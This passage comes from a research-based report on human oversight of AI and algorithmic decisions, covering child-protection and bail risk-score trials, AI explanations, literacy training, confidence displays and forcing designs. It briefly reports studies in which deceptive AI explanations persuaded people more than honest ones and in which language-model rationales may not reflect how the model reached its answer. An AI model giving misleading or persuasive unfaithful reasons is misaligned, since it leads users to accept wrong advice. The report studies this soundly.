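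The evidence on disparities is weaker. Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers have since traced to a problem with a statistical command. Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than other children, and this gap nearly disappeared among teams with the tool. But the study included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

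Grimon and Mills also conclude that teams with the score would outperform the algorithm alone. The trial did not test this directly, because the law would not allow the algorithm to decide cases by itself. Instead, the researchers estimated the results of a hypothetical rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the team and the rule agreed, the researchers used the actual outcome. Where only the team investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favors the algorithm. Where only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

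Assuming realistic benefits, children did better with the teams than under this rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. For children's health, the evidence that the teams did better than the algorithm alone is therefore weaker than the evidence that they did better than people alone. The evidence on who gets investigated is clearer because it requires fewer assumptions. The rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did on their own.

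A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, also found benefits. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. They randomized whether the supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

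The trials show that access to a score can help, but only Northampton's supervisors concentrated on high-scoring children. Repeat referrals fell in Northampton and did not change significantly in Colorado. They are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on who happens to be watching a family. Foster care may also account for some of Northampton's decline, since a child moved there has left the home that prompted the first report.

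A score's influence may also fade. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western U.S. county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, teams with access to the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk referrals and chose the less intrusive type of investigation more often. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change, and the effects weakened over time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, so the study is not fully independent of the tool's makers, though its modest results do little to promote the tool.

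### When the displayed scores were wrong

Neither child-protection trial planted errors in the score, so neither directly shows whether staff notice a bad one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined this using a software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The fault made the county's tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show hotline staff the wrong risk scores, which the researchers later compared with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding its recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

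This is better evidence of error detection than most online experiments offer, because the staff were doing their ordinary work and nobody had planted the errors for them to find. Overrides were more common where the tool had malfunctioned, but the study does not show that they were accurate enough to improve decisions overall. A miscalculated score can still point to the right decision, and a correctly calculated one can point to the wrong decision.

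### Why discretion helped in some settings

These studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The child-protection trials compare officials who have a score with officials who don't, while Angelova and colleagues compare judges who have a score with the algorithm alone. The judges they studied could have made better decisions with the algorithm than without it and still have done worse than the algorithm alone.

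Differences in information probably explain some of the rest. The Colorado score contained nothing about the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Workers knew about this gap because they had practiced before the trial on examples such as a child with no history, who would receive a low score even if a caller had described clear sexual abuse. In Allegheny County, staff may have noticed wrong scores because they could check the family's records themselves. Judges also had information that the bail algorithm did not use, but most of them made worse decisions with it. Extra information helps only if it is relevant to the outcome and the official gives it the right weight.

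Group decision-making is another possible explanation. Colorado's teams had to agree unanimously, while each bail judge decided alone, and a group may correct one member's overreaction to a recent case. The evidence for this is limited. Team size varied from day to day in Colorado, and some disparities shrank more in larger teams, but the researchers did not assign team size at random and could not detect a difference in children's health. The western county studied by Haim and Vaithianathan also used teams, and the score had only modest effects there.

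Feedback seems less likely to explain the difference, since officials in both fields receive little of it. Judges hear about people who reoffend after release but not about those they detained needlessly, so they may become too strict with experience. The Colorado teams did not see the hospital records that revealed their mistakes. Public scrutiny, a cruder form of feedback, has not helped either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates barely changed.

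The advice also differed in form, since the bail judges received a recommendation and the Colorado teams received only a number. A recommendation can influence decisions beyond the effect of the prediction behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. A number alone may leave more of the judgment to the official, but none of these studies randomly assigned officials to one form or the other.

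### Access to a score and a duty to oversee it

The trials in Colorado, Dane County and Northampton County gave a risk score, in randomly chosen cases, to officials who already had the power to decide. None of them randomly added a person to an automated system, which is the change that human oversight laws require. The Colorado results give other counties good reason to offer their social workers a similar tool, but they don't show that a bank whose software already refuses loans would make fewer wrongful refusals if it added a loan officer. The field studies' only evidence on that question is the estimated comparisons with an algorithm acting alone, and those comparisons conflict.

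The trials also did not vary the rules for how officials had to use the score. Colorado's teams were not required to consult it, explain a departure from it or watch for malfunctions. They did have training, several colleagues in the room and time to talk, and a quarter of their discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. A reviewer who works alone, approving files to meet a legal duty, might have none of these.

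Allegheny County gives the score a more formal role. According to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 sets the default to an investigation, and a score of 1 to 12 sets it to no investigation if every child is at least seven. Supervisors may override either default and regularly do. Because the official has to act to depart from the algorithm, this is closer to the oversight legislators imagine.

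Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate whether mandatory investigations of high-scoring families would have helped in Colorado. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandate might have protected some of them. With the tool, their harm index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.070 for the reduction). Teams that could see the score were already finding many of the children a mandate would have reached, so forcing more visits would have taken staff time and intruded on more families for a comparatively small gain.

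## Explanations given to the people who use AI advice

The Colorado teams saw a number with no reasons attached. European law assumes that reviewers need more. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers often try to meet this requirement by showing a reason beside each recommendation. (Applicants may have a right to an explanation too, but they need it to understand or contest a decision, while the reviewer needs it to make one.)

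The case for explanations rests on the assumption that bad advice will come with a recognizably bad reason. If so, an explanation should raise h (the share of errors fixed) without raising f (the share of correct outputs spoiled). But an explanation could also make every recommendation more convincing, right or wrong, and then h and f would both fall.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the invented bank's score gives an applicant a 24% risk of default, against an average of 10%, and recommends refusing anyone above 20%.

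A feature attribution shows how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. Starting from the average of 10%, it might add 9 points for existing debts and 7 for a short time in the current job, then subtract 2 for a high income, which gives 24%. The officer learns which facts influenced the prediction, but not whether the model should have given them that much weight.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the recommendation. For example, if the applicant had €3,000 less debt, their risk would be 19% and the system would recommend approval. An example-based explanation shows past applicants with similar files and what happened to their loans, and the officer can judge whether those applicants really resemble the current one.

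A narrative explanation gives the reasons in prose, for example that the applicant "carries heavy debts for someone who started a new job four months ago". Software can write this text from a feature attribution. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a guide to explanation methods, describes an alternative in which a system can learn from the reasons officers wrote down for past decisions and explain new cases in the same form and language.

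Language models increasingly write both the recommendation and the reason for it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that the model generates both through the same process. The reason is a plausible justification of the recommendation and may not describe how the model arrived at that recommendation.

How much any of these explanations helps depends on why the score is wrong. Suppose the applicant repaid a large loan last month, but the file still lists it. If a feature attribution shows debt as the main factor, the officer can check the debt entry and confirm the error with a bank statement. But if the applicant is about to start a much better job that the file does not mention, none of the four explanations will reveal the mistake.

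### What explanations add to the advice itself

The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 explainable AI (XAI) experiments from 27 articles. All the experiments measured how often people chose correctly between two options and used feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples as explanations. Haag excluded studies in which participants only had to predict the AI's answer, the simplified task that gave a misleading result in the meal experiment.

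| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The effect of 0.52 reflects both the AI's prediction and its explanation, because participants received the two together. A person who is right 60% of the time will improve by following an AI that is right 80% of the time, even if the explanation is gibberish. Only the comparison between AI with and without explanations tests what explanations add, because it holds the prediction constant. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 amounts to about six points and an effect of 0.09 to about one.

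The second estimate is also fairly precise. Its whole interval lies below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, so the average benefit is probably smaller than that. Results varied across experiments, and a few outliers accounted for most of the variation.

The estimate of 0.09 may be too high, because studies at greater risk of bias found larger effects on average. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist that covers, among other things, how researchers assigned participants to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The 17 studies at low risk had an average effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The average was 0.11 in studies where the checklist raised some concerns and 0.28 in the few at high risk.

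Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the intervals for the last two run from well below zero to above 0.2. Examples may still be better for some tasks, as they were for judging meals. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the particular task matters more than its type.

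The data have two limitations. Some of the groups without explanations saw the AI's confidence in its answer, which may have helped them and narrowed the gap. More importantly, total accuracy combines the cases where the AI was right with those where it was wrong. Unchanged total accuracy could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations changed behavior in ways that canceled out.

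### How a reason raises agreement with wrong advice

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) looked at the two kinds of case separately. They recruited 320 people online to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw no explanation of the prediction. Others saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which usually appeared word by word to discourage skipping. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right, feedback that few real reviewers get.

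Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions, although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to reduce it. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. This increase leveled off as the language grew more extreme, possibly because people found the extreme language unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

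An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in accuracy. An AI is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 80% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones:

accuracy without explanations = 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 68%

Explanations then raise acceptance to 86% for correct predictions and 74% for wrong ones:

accuracy with explanations = 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 68%

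The reviewer now agrees with the AI in 82% of cases, up from 74%, but fixes only 26% of its errors, down from 40%. A manager would see no change in accuracy and might take the higher agreement as a sign that staff had come to understand the system.

Persuasion can even improve accuracy. If acceptance of right and wrong predictions had each risen by ten points, accuracy would have gone up by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. The hypothetical loan officer, whose overrides do more harm than good, would make fewer mistakes if explanations led the officer to stop overriding the score. But the bank's decisions would then be only as accurate as the score, and the officer's review would not catch any of the score's errors. An experiment on explanations therefore needs to report h and f as well as total accuracy.

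A medical study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 measured the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. Nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images with an AI's help, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's own department. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, while an answer with a written explanation reduced it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, the written explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. Written explanations also often made laypeople more confident in wrong diagnoses.

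Physicians resisted the wrong explanations much better, but they gained little from the correct ones. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the answer alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had explanations. That could be useful, since a physician who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order another test or ask a colleague.

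The results for laypeople cast doubt on the idea that people can recognize bad advice by the bad reasons given for it. In the same study, people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. In a 2025 online experiment with 589 participants, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. Few providers would write deceptive explanations on purpose, but the finding shows that people without special knowledge cannot assume a false argument will sound weaker than a true one.

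### Screening real proposals

Online participants have little at stake, but a field experiment at MIT Solve, a program that funds ventures with a social purpose, tested explanations on real submissions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for a global health competition and made 3,002 decisions. Seventy-two evaluators were experts connected with the program, and the other 156 were screeners from the wider community.

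The evaluators decided whether each proposal was good enough to advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions and measured the quality of the decisions by comparing them with those of four human experts.

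*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the latest version of the research, in which bare recommendations improved the quality of decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject proposals, including some that the expert panel would have advanced. The 2025 conference version reported that both forms of AI advice were better than screening without AI. The two versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but adding a rationale did not improve on the bare recommendation in either version.

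Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports figures from the latest version: evaluators who worked without AI reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time, and those who saw its advice did so about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Most of the increase in agreement therefore came from the recommendation. The rationale affected particular decisions, especially rejections. Evaluators who saw it advanced fewer weak proposals but also rejected substantially more strong ones.

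Whether that tradeoff is bad depends on the setting. Later reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that passes the first round, but a strong one that fails is eliminated. In fraud detection, a bank might prefer the opposite balance and accept more false alarms to catch more fraud. The benchmark also calls for some caution, because four experts who disagree with an evaluator about a proposal's promise may be wrong, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected ideas would have worked.

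*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, suggests that rationales are more persuasive on matters of judgment than on matters of fact. On the competition's objective criteria, evaluators followed the AI about equally often with and without a rationale. On the subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave one. Experts and community screeners responded similarly, whereas physicians and laypeople in the skin study differed. Expertise may protect people less when they have no facts to check an argument against.

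Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. Evaluators who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. The researchers did not assign people to engage more or less, so people who already doubted the advice may have clicked more. Still, the result is consistent with the hope that explanations let people check the AI's reasons and sometimes reject them.

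### Choosing not to see the reason

All these experiments showed people the explanation without their asking for it, but in ordinary software users often have to click a button to see it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied whether people want to see explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They could choose whether to see an AI's prediction of the risk of default and whether to see an explanation of that prediction.

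The groups differed mainly in how they were paid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem also describes this second difference as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 54% of them avoided the explanation, compared with about 45% of those with a fixed bonus.

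Chan concludes that people avoided the explanations so that they could follow the AI without confronting its discrimination. The explanations could reveal that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it was more profitable for them. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. This strongly supports Chan's conclusion, because people who only wanted to save time would have skipped a financial explanation too.

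In a second experiment, Chan asked participants to predict repayment and measured how much they would pay for an explanation. Participants undervalued the explanation even when it complemented information that only they had and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how it would be useful when combined with what they already knew.

In Chan's study, participants who saw that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers acted on that information. An experiment that scored only predictive accuracy would have missed this benefit or even counted it as a loss. Feature attributions may therefore be better at exposing unacceptable reasons than at exposing wrong answers. But the people best placed to notice discrimination were more likely to avoid the explanation when their pay depended on the outcome, as a real loan officer's often does. If a bank offers explanations only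 on request, its officers must ask for them to get the information. Showing explanations by default would remove that choice, but it would not guarantee that anyone reads them, since some participants in the student experiment missed a hidden instruction.

The participants were playing a role for a dollar. Professional lenders have legal duties and may be inspected, which could make them more willing to look at the explanations. They also stand to earn much larger bonuses.

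### When a reason makes checking cheaper

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain from it. They use this to explain why so many explanations fail. In their view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task from scratch.

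Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. Participants could check the AI's answer by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Vasconcelos noted that both took the same effort, so it was unsurprising that people just accepted the answer.

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people across five studies solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze is slow, but checking a path already drawn through it is quick, because a path that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. Over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and on how much money was at stake. Explanations did reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

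The reasoning also works with money. Checking pays for the reviewer when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching an error > cost of checking

Suppose the loan officer's time costs €30 an hour, the score is wrong in 10% of cases, and a check always reveals an error. If each error caught is worth €20 to the officer in bonuses or reputation, a check is worth 0.1 × €20 = €2, or four minutes of the officer's time. Analyzing the whole file again takes 20 minutes, so the officer does better to accept the recommendation without checking it. If the explanation points to a debt that the officer can confirm in one minute, checking is worthwhile. But if the score is wrong in only 1% of cases, a check is worth just 24 seconds, and the officer has no reason to read even that explanation. Unless employers reward staff for catching errors, more accurate AI gives reviewers less reason to use explanations.

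This account fits much of the other evidence. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the narratives interpreted facts that were already in the table, and readers could not use them to confirm whether a student would pass. In the MIT Solve experiment, rationales increased agreement on the subjective criteria, where there was little to check. The account was not developed to explain these experiments, which counts in its favor. But neither experiment varied how much effort checking took, so other differences between the tasks could explain the results.

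Some medical explanations may help because physicians can check them. Spitzer (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians diagnosed written radiology cases with advice from a language model. Diagnoses were 7.2% more accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave its standard output without an explanation (p = 0.040), and 9.7% more accurate than when it listed several possible diagnoses (p = 0.004). A physician can compare each step with the findings in the case and see where the argument goes wrong. Explanations of skin lesions refer to visual signs that take training to recognize, so a layperson cannot check them in this way. The physicians in the skin study had that training and still did no better with explanations, so expertise alone does not account for the gain. Step-by-step reasoning about a written case may be easier to check than a description of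 an ambiguous image.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two features that can make errors easier to find when people ask language models factual questions. In an experiment with 308 participants, explanations on their own increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as in the studies of narratives. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

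Readers can check a claim against its source, while a contradiction reveals a problem without any outside checking. The invented bank could therefore link each reason to the document behind it, so that clicking "heavy debts" opens the dated loan statement. Contradictions are harder to use because no provider would add them deliberately. But a developer who trains a model to write smoother explanations may remove one of the few signs by which users recognize a wrong answer, unless the training also removes the errors.

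## Training, accuracy information and forced independent judgment

Some safeguards prepare people to judge an AI's recommendations instead of explaining each one. They include training about AI, figures on how often a system is right, and a requirement that people decide before they see its answer. Each is meant to get people to follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

### The duty to train staff

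Article 4 of the AI Act, which deals with training, originally required firms that provide or use AI to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as far as they could (European Union, *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024). The European Union replaced that text in July 2026. Firms must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

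Lawmakers explained that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular, though they still called literacy a strategic priority. Their explanation includes no evidence on whether training changes how people use AI.

The duty covers firms of every size and sector, including those that only use chatbots. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the law prescribes no format, standard course or certificate. It advises firms to record what their training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care if someone comes to harm. It also recommends checking whether the training met its objectives, but each firm sets those objectives itself. The invented bank could probably comply by showing its loan officers a suitable video, even if they caught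 no more wrong scores afterwards.

### Short lessons and longer ones

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested the kind of text a firm might hand out. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a lesson that took about three and a half minutes longer. The lesson also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The students then worked on eight math puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

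Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19% in the control group (p = 0.025).

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than a study of 36 students can support. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance that runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson could have cut over-reliance in half or made it worse. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had skimmed the lesson but did not apply this rule to the control text, which should have made the lesson look better than it was.

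Doubting ChatGPT seldom helped these students. They rejected 48% of the wrong recommendations but solved the puzzle in only 32% of those cases. Overall they got 43% of the puzzles right, whereas accepting every recommendation would have given them 50%. The researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a student rejected it, so rejecting a correct recommendation guaranteed a wrong answer. Even if a lesson about AI teaches people to doubt an answer, they still need to know enough math to correct it. An employer could address this by letting reviewers who doubt an answer pass the case to someone with more expertise.

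Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which lessons worked better. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, a research center at Paderborn University, describes experiments with a general warning that did not tell people when to doubt the AI. People classified images with advice that became less reliable over time. Urging them to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

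Randomized comparisons of longer training with no training seem to be rare. All 44 physicians in the planted-error trial had taken the same 20-hour course, so the trial had no untrained group. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested a two-hour workshop for French students aged 13 to 15. Two days later, 116 students used a chatbot to solve six science problems; 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

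Students who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The analysis also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test.

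The workshop was longer than the Estonian lesson, and its students also predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it and saw the result. This practice may have mattered more than the extra time. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found that only ten of the studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

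When people received both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, and the one for explanations with feedback includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is also scarce in real work. For example, a loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. A bank could still provide some feedback in training by using old loans with known outcomes.

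Employers may learn little from evaluating AI training with a self-rating questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who had role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did, with an effect size of about 0.6. But Clerc and colleagues found that students' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they used a chatbot or how well they did. In a study reported in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, AI-literate users even overestimated their own performance more than novices did.

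Paying people for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Payment raised people's accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without AI reached 27%.

### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A designer can tell people how reliable a particular system is instead of teaching them about AI in general. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) review experiments on stated accuracy, which is the share of test cases the system got right, and on confidence scores, which are the system's estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. In most of the experiments, people followed the AI more when either number was higher. In Cau and Spano's own study, 288 people deciding on loan applications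 also relied on the AI more when its confidence was high.

A system's stated accuracy is the same for every case, so it can change how willing people are to follow the system, but they can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. A confidence score for each answer could help with that if it were well calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% were right about 80% of the time. However, Cau and Spano cite an experiment on predicting incomes in which confidence scores influenced whom people agreed with but did not measurably improve their accuracy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that people rely less on incorrect answers when the AI expresses doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

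A 2026 trial involved 72 physicians who had been through AI training. Half of them saw the language model's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a traffic-light rating of its advice drawn from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

These physicians saw the traffic light and the accuracy figure together, so the trial can't show which one helped or whether each works only alongside the other. For example, a physician may need to know that the model often errs before taking a red light seriously. To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare four groups: one shown neither, one shown only the traffic light, one shown only the accuracy figure and one shown both. Splitting 72 physicians this way would leave 18 in each group, probably too few to detect anything but a large difference.

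The traffic light may have done more, since it can vary from case to case. A bare benchmark score is also hard to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of an everyday user trying to make sense of a score of 85% on a well-known test, and recommends simpler summaries of how a system is likely to perform.

But a traffic light can be wrong, and then it reassures people about exactly the advice they should question. Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a physician without ratings catches half of them. With ratings, the physician looks harder at anything marked red and catches 80% of the errors there, but relaxes under a green light and catches only 20%. If g is the share of wrong recommendations that get a green light, then

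errors caught = 200 × [0.8(1 − g) + 0.2g] = 160 − 120g

When g is 25%, the physician catches 130 errors, 30 more than without the ratings. But 50 errors now carry a green light, and the physician catches only 10 of those instead of 25. When g is 60%, the total falls to 88, which is worse than having no ratings. The break-even point is 50%. The important measure is therefore how often the rating models approve a wrong answer, which their overall accuracy may hide. Language models that learned from similar data may well miss the same errors.

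*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers to clinical questions with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, but they were more likely to accept its answers when it gave a supporting citation, whether the answers were right or wrong. When a physician had been wrong alone and the model was right, the physician adopted its answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted its answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one.

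These figures come from sorting the model's answers by whether they had a citation, so the wrong answers with citations may simply have been more plausible. The figures also conflict with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which sources made people rely less on incorrect answers. Perhaps people in that experiment used the sources to check the claims, whereas busy physicians took a citation itself as a sign of quality.

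Adding detail to the advice can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 67.8% of the AI's correct advice in the first of four display conditions and 77.4% in the last, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Appropriate responses rose from about 62% of trials to 67% because the AI was right in 75% of trials, but people were no better at telling good advice from bad.

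### Deciding before seeing the AI

A designer can also hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given one. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the approach comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). *AI Watchdog* (2026) says these designs withhold information or require a judgment before the recommendation appears, and cites the 2021 experiment as evidence that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

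Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should help for two reasons. People who see the answer first tend to anchor on it, meaning they treat it as a reference point and adjust too little from it. Deciding first also lets people notice when they disagree with the AI. Suppose the invented bank's officer is right about 80% of files when working alone, the score is right about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 files, the officer will disagree with the score on eight of the ten it gets wrong and 18 of the 90 it gets right. Those 26 files deserve a second look, but the score is right on most of them. An officer who always sticks to the first judgment will be right on 80% of files, ten points below the score alone.

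The main cost is the officer's time. At 20 minutes per file and €30 an hour, as before, an independent judgment costs €10. Suppose it raises the share of AI errors that the officer fixes by 20 percentage points, without leading the officer to override any more correct recommendations. If the score is wrong on 10% of files, the bank gains 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 corrections per file, so each extra correction costs €10 / 0.02 = €500. That may be worth paying to prevent a bad mortgage but not a bad €300 overdraft.

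Users also dislike being slowed down. In the 2021 experiment, people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance to be frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A firm that chooses software by user satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective designs, much as people in the meal experiment preferred the less useful explanations.

Later evidence is mixed. According to several 2024 studies cited by Cau and Spano, the gains from deciding first may come from people moving toward the AI's answers, including wrong ones, rather than from better thinking. This is consistent with the student-record experiment by Spillner and colleagues, in which participants decided first but did only about as well as the AI alone. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that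 AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If that result holds more widely, forced judgment is least useful for the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking.

Recording a reviewer's first judgment is useful even if making one changes few decisions. An employer can count how often reviewers abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's and how often they corrected a wrong one. Most review systems record only the final decision, so employers can't tell reviewers who agreed with the AI from those who gave in to it.

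### Disclosing the quality of AI products

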